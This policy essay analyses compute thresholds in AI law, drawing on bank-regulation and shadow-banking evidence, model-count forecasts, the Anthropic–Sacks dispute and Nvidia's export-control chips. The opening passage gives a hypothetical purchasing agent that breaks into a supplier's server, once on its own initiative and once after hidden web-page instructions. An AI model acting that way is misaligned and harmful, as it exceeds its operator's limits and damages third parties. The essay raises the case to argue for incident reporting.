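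Federal guidance published on 16 October 2026 comes closer to an activity rule. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It defines a control incident as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The guidance is voluntary, but lawmakers could use this definition to require organisations to report control incidents within 72 hours, whatever the size of the organisation or model.

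Suppose a company with five employees fine-tunes an open-weight model with 10^22 operations and uses it as a purchasing agent. While looking for a lower price, the agent breaks into a supplier's server. The company has no reporting duty under the three state laws, but this rule would require it to report the break-in. If the agent broke in because an attacker had hidden instructions on a web page, the federal definition would exclude the incident, because it counts an attacker's instructions as instructions. A reporting law should cover both cases, because the supplier suffers the same harm and other companies need the same warning.

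The rule should require reports only of serious events, such as a break-in, an injury or a large unauthorised payment, or the authorities will receive more reports than they can read. It won't reach someone who misuses a model in private and has good reason not to report it. The rule could also reasonably require small developers to keep a short record of which model they started from and what they changed, and to avoid false claims about safety. Published frameworks, yearly audits and full evaluations should wait until a quick test or an incident gives a specific reason for concern.

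## Updating and indexing thresholds

A threshold can become stricter or looser without anyone amending it. The $10,000 threshold for American banks' reports of cash transactions has not changed since the early 1970s. Zywicki (2026), in *Regulatory Tripwires*, puts the equivalent today at more than $80,000. Inflation has extended the rule to many payments it would not have covered originally, and banks and other businesses now file around 20 million reports a year. Zywicki argues that so many low-value reports can hide the suspicious ones.

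His paper is advocacy, and its recommendations include repealing or reforming several bank thresholds. Its publisher, the International Center for Law & Economics, discloses that it takes money from companies and individuals, including firms with interests for and against the ideas the center supports. That funding matters more for the recommendations than for the inflation figure, which is ordinary arithmetic.

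### The bank threshold that rose fivefold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules should still apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. Inflation alone would have raised the original figure to less than $60 billion over those eight years, so Congress was choosing to regulate fewer banks strictly rather than just keeping the threshold up to date.

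Supporters of the change argued that mid-sized banks were paying to comply with rules meant for the largest banks. Zywicki cites an estimate that crossing the $50 billion threshold adds about $4.16 million a year in regulatory costs, equivalent to 52 more compliance officers. That is a small sum for a bank of that size, although the estimate leaves out indirect costs.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and more than $200 billion two years later. It failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw most of their money within two days. In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first and then its own supervisors, who had been slow to see the problems and to act on them. It also found that the changes after 2018 had lowered standards and made supervision less assertive.

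Under the earlier rules, SVB would have needed enough easily sold assets to cover a month of heavy withdrawals. According to the review, it would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. A shortfall might have forced the bank to act sooner, but it might still have failed. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the rule changes at the Federal Reserve, disputed that they contributed to the failure.

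Zywicki takes the SVB case as evidence that asset size is an imperfect measure of risk. The case also shows that a firm can grow faster than a regulator's rules take effect. SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but because of transition periods it would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024.

Some American thresholds now adjust automatically. Zywicki gives the example of mortgage reporting rules, which exempt lenders below an asset size that rises with inflation. In November 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation raised several of its thresholds and arranged to adjust them every two years in line with consumer prices. For instance, it raised the asset size at which a bank needs an independent yearly audit from $500 million to $1 billion. A 2025 Senate bill, the STREAMLINE Act, would raise the threshold for cash reports to $30,000 and then adjust it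 every five years.

Indexing works well for sums of money because there is an official price index that most people accept. Training compute has no such index, and it isn't obvious whether one should rise or fall.

### Two reasons to move the line in opposite directions

Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years (10^26 ÷ 3^3). A law meant to keep covering that capability would then need a lower threshold.

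The largest training runs keep growing. If they grow fivefold a year, they will be 125 times as large in three years, and a fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are far behind the leading ones. A law meant to cover only the leading developers would have to raise its threshold.

The table shows both effects on a threshold of 10^26 operations, assuming that the largest run today takes 10^27.

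| Years from now | Compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 today | Largest training run | Threshold as a share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^27 | 2% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^29 | 0.08% |

After three years, a threshold that followed the capability would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 operations, while one kept at a tenth of the largest training run would rise to 1.25 × 10^28, more than 3,000 times higher. No single number can track both, so lawmakers have to decide whether they are regulating a level of danger or a group of leading companies. A threshold left at 10^26 would miss efficient models that have the capability and include others that are far behind the leaders.

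Falling hardware prices add to the case for raising the threshold, because they allow smaller companies to reach it. At the 2024 prices cited earlier, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million to $100 million. If the price of an operation halved every two years, the same run would cost $17.5 million to $25 million in 2028.

Two thresholds would serve the two aims better than one. The lower threshold, which regulators could reduce as methods improve, would trigger a quick test or a short report. The higher one, which could rise with the size of the largest training runs, would trigger audits and detailed frameworks. The EU already has two thresholds, but neither adjusts automatically.

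### How many models a fixed line will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass the European and American compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected how much compute the world would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes based on the pattern of earlier years.

| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 (90% range) |
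|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45–148 |

They also expected the number of new models above the threshold to rise every year. A regulator that could handle the first year's reports might therefore fall behind by the third, even if the law stayed the same.

Epoch AI predicted in the same spring that there would be about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, roughly in line with Kumar and Manning's range for 2028.

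So far, the number of models above 10^26 seems to be behind Kumar and Manning's projection. Only a handful exceeded that figure in mid-2026, according to the legal summary cited earlier. If a handful means five, the total would have to grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year to reach the bottom of their range and 3.9 a year to reach the top. Such growth is possible, since the largest runs may grow fivefold a year, but the upper part of the range now looks hard to reach.

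By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. That count would have to multiply by only about 1.4 to 1.9 each year to reach the forecast range of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, so this forecast looks more likely to hold.

Both counts are probably too low, because many companies no longer publish enough information for outsiders to estimate their compute. The forecasts also depend on developers continuing to divide their compute as they have in the past. Fewer models will exceed the threshold if developers use more of their compute for inference or for experiments that never become a released model, and more will if many developers start releasing several large models a year.

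The number of models is also a poor guide to the number of companies with duties. One developer might account for ten of the models above 10^26, and a single framework could cover all ten.

### A line that follows the largest run

Lawmakers could define the threshold as a share of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a version that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that compute. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 models a year would qualify between 2025 and 2028, while the number qualifying under each fixed threshold would rise. A regulator could plan its staffing around a steady number.

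The difficulty with setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far is that a model's status depends on what other companies do. Suppose the largest run took 2 × 10^26 operations, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10^25. The rules therefore cover a company's model trained with 4 × 10^25. A year later, a rival completes a run of 10^27 and the threshold rises to 10^26. The rules no longer cover the first company's model, although it is as capable as before and the same customers are using it. A law could avoid this by keeping the duties in place for as long as a developer offers the model.

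If a threshold is tied to the largest training run, regulators need to know how much compute that run used, and officials in Washington or Brussels may have no reliable figure for a run in China. One disappointing model could also raise the threshold for every developer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-4.5 would have continued to set the threshold after OpenAI had moved on to a more efficient model.

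A regulator could solve these problems by collecting compute figures in confidence and announcing the threshold once a year, so that developers would know it before they planned a run. But a relative threshold covers only models near the frontier, so it should not be the only protection against a capability that stays dangerous even when it takes less compute to achieve.

### Who can change the number

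| Law, bill or proposal | Who acts first | Direction | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up or down | Parliament or the Council can block the change |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | Up or down | The legislature has to pass a new law |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Takes effect after at least 180 days |
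| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Secretary of Energy | A new definition | Congress has to approve it by joint resolution |

The EU has the strongest of these powers. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it makes under powers in an existing law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The Commission can change its 10^23 rule of thumb and its one-third rule for modifiers more easily, because both are only in guidelines.

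California's Department of Technology is due to make its first yearly recommendations around January 2027, but the legislature can ignore them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation who counted as a covered developer, but legislators removed that power before the law passed. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold an acceptable starting point, warned that it might miss some powerful models and said regulators should be able to update the rules.

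The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds at least every two years, with a published explanation. Under section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary must aim for thresholds that cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary must consider factors including algorithmic efficiency, hardware efficiency, training costs and inflation, but the section allows the thresholds only to be raised.

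Greater algorithmic efficiency is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. Suppose a review in 2029 found that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a biological weapon. The Under Secretary could publish that finding, but Congress would have to amend the law to extend the bill's duties to those models.

A power to move thresholds only in developers' favour protects small developers from an official who might want to regulate them. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi reports that the first analysis of the bill he saw objected that the regulator could move the thresholds, and that this might harm open-source AI. The objection has little force under the July text, which would allow only changes that favour developers.

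A better compromise would allow the compute threshold to be raised or lowered, but set a floor. For example, the Under Secretary could lower it as far as 10^25 after publishing test results and inviting comments, while anything lower would need a vote in Congress. The sponsors are already rewriting the bill, so they could still make this change.

Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the 2025 Senate bill, a new definition from the Secretary of Energy would have no effect until Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update. This makes sudden changes unlikely, but it also makes any change unlikely if Congress is divided or busy. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even letting an agency make updates itself would fully solve the problem, which is one reason they prefer to regulate large companies.

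### Why a formula would be unreliable

An automatic formula would avoid lobbying over each change, and it could still work for the money amounts in AI laws. It would be much riskier for compute, because estimates of yearly efficiency gains vary widely. Those cited earlier run from about two to six times, and some are far higher. Over three years, a formula based on the low figure would reduce a threshold of 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25, while one based on the high figure would reduce it to about 4.6 × 10^23. The second threshold would be 27 times lower than the first, even though both formulas are meant to track the same technical trend.

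Regulators could instead look each year for the smallest model that passes a test for a particular dangerous capability. If that model used 5 × 10^25 operations one year and 1.5 × 10^25 the next, they would have direct evidence for lowering the threshold. The method would work best for capabilities with good tests. Regulators would have to test some models below the current threshold, and small models that nobody had tested could still be dangerous.

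Developers would also need notice of threshold changes. A large training run takes months to plan and carry out, so a company could start a run under the existing threshold and finish it over a new one. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay is a reasonable protection against this.

### The dispute over 10^25

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, argued publicly about, among other things, where to set the threshold. The argument began with a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often use a high training threshold, so the lower European figure was an unusual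 choice.

The framework would adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation but has no formula for updating the compute threshold. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, because the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall.

On 16 October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

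Sacks responded the next day with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for further legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it included mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models and a possible waiting period before they use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Sacks said a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would impose costs on smaller firms that richer laboratories could absorb more easily. That threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly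 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Sacks says the bill sets its compute threshold at 10^25, but the reports in The Straits Times and CNA don't give a figure. His figure is plausible because it matches the June framework, though the bill and the framework may differ in other ways. Even the company-size test is uncertain, because Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes that test only as it stood in the framework and calls the bill an early, private draft.

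Sacks's argument depends largely on whether the bill keeps the size test. With the test, a start-up with $30 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no duties, even if it trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered, although few people would call it a frontier laboratory. If the bill dropped the test, Sacks would be right that it could reach many small developers.

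He also has some reason to say "eventually." At 3% inflation, a $500 million threshold indexed to consumer prices would rise to about $546 million after three years. In the same period, a company whose AI revenue doubled every year would grow from $70 million to $560 million and pass the threshold. Indexing to consumer prices therefore does little to limit the test to the leaders in a fast-growing industry.

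Anthropic could use efficiency gains to make a good argument about danger. The revoked executive order set its threshold at 10^26 in October 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has since fallen threefold a year, the equivalent today is about 3.7 × 10^24, so a 10^25 threshold would exempt more capable models than the order's did when it was new. Sacks could reply with a comparison that is also correct but concerns who is at the frontier. No known model had reached 10^26 in 2023, whereas the best models now exceed 10^25 a hundredfold.

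Both sides have something to gain. Anthropic sells frontier models and can afford evaluations that might strain a smaller competitor, though the bill would also increase its own duties. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Sacks comes from an industry that invests in start-ups, and he has opposed Anthropic's policies for some time. In October 2025, he accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to its own advantage. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark defended simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups.

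When Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier in September, Sacks answered that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without government permission. His post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), also objected to outside evaluators policing companies that aren't at the frontier. A high threshold would fit that view, but it would also suit investors in companies just below it.

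Many AI safety advocates attacked the draft from the other direction. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, listed four main criticisms, which concerned limits on state laws, the power to block models, the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether the draft accounted for the summer's safety incidents. The compute threshold wasn't among them. Cimino said Anthropic would revise parts of the text.

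The draft's provisions for updating its compute threshold may matter more than the initial figure. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill's rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent" compared with those in the FRONTIER Act. Bullock thought this might be because a president who disliked a particular AI company could misuse such powers. But if no agency could change a 10^25 threshold, only Congress could correct it. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year from 10^27, the threshold would fall from 1% of the largest run to less than 0.01% in three years.

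## Where the comparison with shadow banking fails

Banks used conduits because the rules made it cheaper to hold loans in them, investors accepted the conduits' commercial paper as a close substitute for bank debt, and the banks still bore the losses. AI differs on each point. Developers have reasons besides regulation to use less compute, a substitute for a regulated model usually arrives later, and a model's risks don't spread the way a bank's do.

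### Why mortgage lending left the banks

Even in finance, regulation explains only part of the shift to shadow banks. Their share of new US home loans rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much of that growth came from tighter bank regulation and how much from better technology, such as fully online applications.

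Seru and his co-authors began by comparing counties where local banks were under more and less regulatory pressure. In *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks*, Seru (2019) lists these pressures. Banks had to raise more capital, faced stricter treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, defended lawsuits over past lending, and in some cases came under a different supervisor. Where the pressure was greater, banks cut their mortgage lending more and shadow banks grew faster, a pattern that better technology alone would not explain.

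Buchak and colleagues built a model in which borrowers choose between banks, ordinary shadow banks and online lenders. They fitted it to actual prices and market shares, then calculated how much shadow banks would have grown nationally without the changes in regulation or technology. They attributed roughly 60% of the growth to regulation and roughly 30% to technology.

These percentages are less certain than the county comparison, because the model estimates the regulatory burden indirectly, from prices and market shares. Other things were also hurting banks at the time, and Sarto and Wang (2023) point to falling interest rates. Banks' cheap deposits give them an advantage over lenders that borrow from investors, but this advantage shrinks as rates fall.

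Regulation can also move business to firms that aren't trying to escape it. The US Liquidity Coverage Ratio requires large banks to hold assets they can sell quickly, and it favours securities backed by certain government-insured mortgages. This raised the price of those securities, which made it cheaper for non-bank lenders to fund such loans. Gete and Reher (2020), in *Mortgage Securitization and Shadow Bank Lending*, attribute 22% of non-banks' growth in mortgage market share between 2013 and 2015 to this effect. The 60% attributed to regulation is therefore not a measure of avoidance.

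### How researchers detect banks staying below a threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act imposed extra rules on banks at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) used about 40,000 quarterly observations from 2001 to 2019 to look for banks that had stayed small to avoid these rules. Without a threshold, the number of banks should fall smoothly as size increases. An unusually large number of banks just below $10 billion suggests that some are limiting their growth.

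They found such clusters below both thresholds only after the Act passed. They found none at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules began, so a general liking for round numbers doesn't explain the pattern. The clusters also shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

The size of a cluster shows roughly how much the rules cost, because a bank will shrink only if complying would cost more than the profit it gives up:

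cost = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

The cost is measured as a share of yearly profit. The gap, d, is the difference in natural logarithms between the threshold and the size that the largest bank still willing to shrink would have without the rules. Alvero and colleagues estimate that the rules starting at $10 billion cost 0.41% of profit, which makes d about 0.094. A bank that would otherwise have $10.9 billion in assets would therefore shrink to $10 billion, while one that would have $12 billion would accept the rules.

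A cost of 0.41% of profit is small, about $656,000 a year for a $10 billion bank earning the average profit in the study. It can still change a bank's behaviour because profit varies little around the most profitable size, so a bank can stay a few per cent smaller and lose almost no profit.

Only about $880,000 of the $4.16 million a year that Zywicki attributes to the $50 billion threshold comes from rules that start at $50 billion. The full amount is the cost of both sets of rules for a $50 billion bank.

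### What the same tests would need in AI

To repeat the bank study, researchers would need to know the training compute of many models on both sides of a threshold, from before and after the law took effect. A cluster of models just below 10^26 operations would be good evidence of avoidance if it appeared only after California's law and there was no similar cluster at, say, 5 × 10^25. For a test like the mortgage study, researchers could compare developers that sell in the EU with those that don't. If only the models of developers selling in the EU clustered just below 10^25, the AI Act would be the likely reason.

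The data aren't good enough yet to show whether models cluster just below compute thresholds. Only a handful of models had passed 10^26 by mid-2026, and an outsider's estimate of training compute can be off by a factor of two or three. That error is too large to reveal a cluster like the one of banks below $10 billion, which came from a range of about 10%. Kumar and Manning's forecast roughly predicts how many models to expect above each threshold, but a shortfall could simply mean that developers were spending more of their compute on inference.

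There is no documented case of a developer limiting its training compute because of a law. This is only weak evidence that none has, because the laws are new and a developer that stays below a threshold doesn't have to explain why. An online guide from humanxai (2026) does recommend setting a hard compute limit below the EU's threshold before starting a large fine-tuning job. But the guide is a minor source that quotes a higher maximum fine than the one for model providers, and it doesn't show that anyone took the advice.

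The best-known apparent fall in training compute, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, was probably not an attempt to avoid regulation. OpenAI released GPT-5 before California's governor signed SB 53, and more efficient training is enough to explain the fall.

### Compliance cost and training cost

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that, besides the reports and frameworks described earlier, California's law requires developers to set up internal channels for whistleblowers and tell employees their rights. No reliable public figure exists for the total cost of complying. Suppose a large developer employs 20 people on compliance at $400,000 each and pays $2 million for an outside audit, or $10 million a year in total. At the 2024 prices cited earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million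 to $100 million, so compliance would add 10% to 14%. For a run of 10^27 operations, about the size used for today's leading models, it would add 1% to 1.4%.

A company planning a run of 10^27 would have to give up nine-tenths of its compute to save that 1%, which makes no commercial sense. But a company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 could cut it by 5%, lose very little capability and save on both computing and paperwork. The evidence from banks suggests some developers in this position will do so. This kind of avoidance isn't very worrying, because it affects only the few models that would have been just above the threshold.

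Companies' own estimates of compliance costs deserve some suspicion. Alvero and colleagues found that banks' self-reported costs were usually much higher than the costs their behaviour implied.

The incentive to avoid the rules would be much stronger under a law that delayed products. If a company expected a new model to bring in $6 billion a year, a 30-day waiting period could cost it about $500 million in sales, or 50 times the cost of compliance in the example. No company is known to have avoided today's disclosure rules, but that is weak evidence of how companies would respond to stricter ones.

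### Nvidia's chips for China

The clearest case of an AI company designing a product to fit a legal limit is Nvidia's response to US export controls. In October 2022, the US government began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Within about a month, Nvidia announced a version of its A100 chip that fell outside the rule.

| US rule | What Nvidia sold instead | What the government did next |
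|---|---|---|
| October 2022: licence required for chips with a performance score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second | A800 and later H800, with links cut to 400 gigabytes a second | Dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, which brought both chips under the rule |
| October 2023: stricter limits, with some controls starting at a score of 2,400 | H20, with a score of 2,368 | Required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then relented that summer |

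The score is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H20 was 1.3% below the lower limit.

Nvidia followed the rules as written and said so openly. Whether that counts as evasion depends on what the government meant the limits to allow. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that she would quickly restrict any chip redesigned around a limit to let China do AI work.

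The redesigned chips were also still useful. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's score under the rule, but it could read data from memory faster, which the rule didn't measure and which helps when running a finished model. An AI developer makes a similar change when it trains a smaller model, which takes less training compute, and gives it more inference compute.

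Nvidia had far more to lose than a developer facing a disclosure law. Its sales in China, including Hong Kong, were about $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. When the US government restricted the H20, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. A developer that passes 10^26 operations can still sell its model to the same customers. It only has to file reports and may face an audit. The chip case shows that AI companies will design to a limit when a market is at stake, but they may not do so just to avoid paperwork.

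### When nobody is trying to avoid the rule

Defenders of the comparison can reply that motive matters much less than the result, since a dangerous model below a threshold is just as dangerous if its developer was only trying to save money. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that the EU's compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as techniques change. This can happen even if no developer is trying to avoid the thresholds.

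Developers can also have mixed motives. Hyperdimensional argues that a threshold gives them one more reason to use less compute. If the law is a tenth of a developer's reason for choosing a smaller model, it is hard to say whether the developer avoided the law.

This reply is right about the danger, but motive still affects which remedy will work. Anti-evasion clauses miss a developer that wasn't trying to escape the rules. Equal treatment would have made the average conduit unprofitable, but it would be much less effective for AI. If lawmakers applied the same duties to small models as to large ones, developers would still build small models because they are cheaper to train and run. Capability will therefore keep moving below a fixed threshold even if the duties above it are very light, which makes this migration harder to stop than the growth of conduits.

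Ordinary technical progress is in one respect easier for regulators to deal with than deliberate evasion. A company that is proud of its efficient model will usually publish the test results, which a company hiding from a regulator won't do. Regulators can use those results to find capable small models without having to prove intent.

### Copies in place of debts

A shadow bank has to fund every loan it makes, and it can't lend the same money again until the first loan is repaid. This limits how fast lending can move out of banks. Loans that lenders could sell moved most easily, while loans they had to keep on their own books mostly stayed with banks.

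A model has no such limit, because anyone with the parameters can copy them and the original still works. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which could be downloaded over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

The share of activity outside the regulatory perimeter is a poor measure of risk in AI. When half of mortgage lending happens outside banks, regulators have good reason to look at it. But 95% of AI models could fall outside the rules without causing any harm, and a single dangerous model could still cause harm if thousands of people had copies.

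AI also lacks the chain of debts that makes a banking crisis spread. When investors stopped renewing the conduits' short-term debt, the sponsoring banks had to find the money at once, which gave other lenders reason to worry about those banks. If an AI developer goes bankrupt, other developers' models don't become more dangerous, and nobody has to sell assets in a panic. The movement of AI capability outside the rules is therefore less worrying than shadow banking in one way, since most models that fall outside the rules impose losses on the public only if someone misuses them or they cause an accident.

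A banking panic can be stopped after it starts. A central bank can lend to firms that have run out of cash, and a sponsor can take a conduit's assets back onto its own books. Nobody can do the equivalent for a published model. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He adds that deletion would be hard to prove to other countries even if the developer had never released the model, because copies are easy to make.

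Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the paper is about preserving governments' ability to halt AI development. It concerns models much more dangerous than most of those now available to download, so its argument doesn't show that today's open releases are a mistake. But its point about copying applies to any model.

Open-weight models can't be recalled after release, which weakens remedies applied at that stage, such as designation and market withdrawal orders. Capital requirements don't transfer well either. A developer could set money aside to compensate victims, but the money wouldn't retrieve the copies. These limits strengthen the earlier case for testing before publication.

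### How much time the delay allows

A conduit could hold a bank's loan from the day the bank made it. AI developers with less compute usually need time to catch up with the leaders, so a dangerous capability will probably appear first at a company the rules already cover. If that company tests its model and reports the result, everyone else gets a warning. This makes migration less worrying than in banking and weakens the case for imposing full evaluations on every small developer from the start.

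The warning may be short, because Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a leading developer finds in January that its model can break into a common type of hospital software. The software's maker might have a fix ready by March, but some hospitals could still be running the old version in May, when an open model can do the same. Four months would help little against a biological threat that required a new vaccine.

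The warning period is also too short to make most new rules. The US government took a year to close the first gap in its chip controls and another 18 months to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. A legislature that waited for the warning before drafting a law would almost certainly be too late.

Earlier reporting would give more warning. If a developer used its new model internally for five months before release and told the government at the start, four months of warning would become nine. But a report that stays with the government, like California's summaries of internal-use risks, won't help a hospital's software supplier.

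There may also be no delay. Someone could steal a leading model's parameters and publish them the same day, or a small developer could be the first to build a model with a narrow but dangerous skill. For the ordinary case, where there is a delay, lawmakers could decide in advance what happens when a leading developer reports a dangerous capability. For example, a public testing body could have 30 days to produce a quick test for that capability, and strong open-weight models would then have to pass the test before being published.
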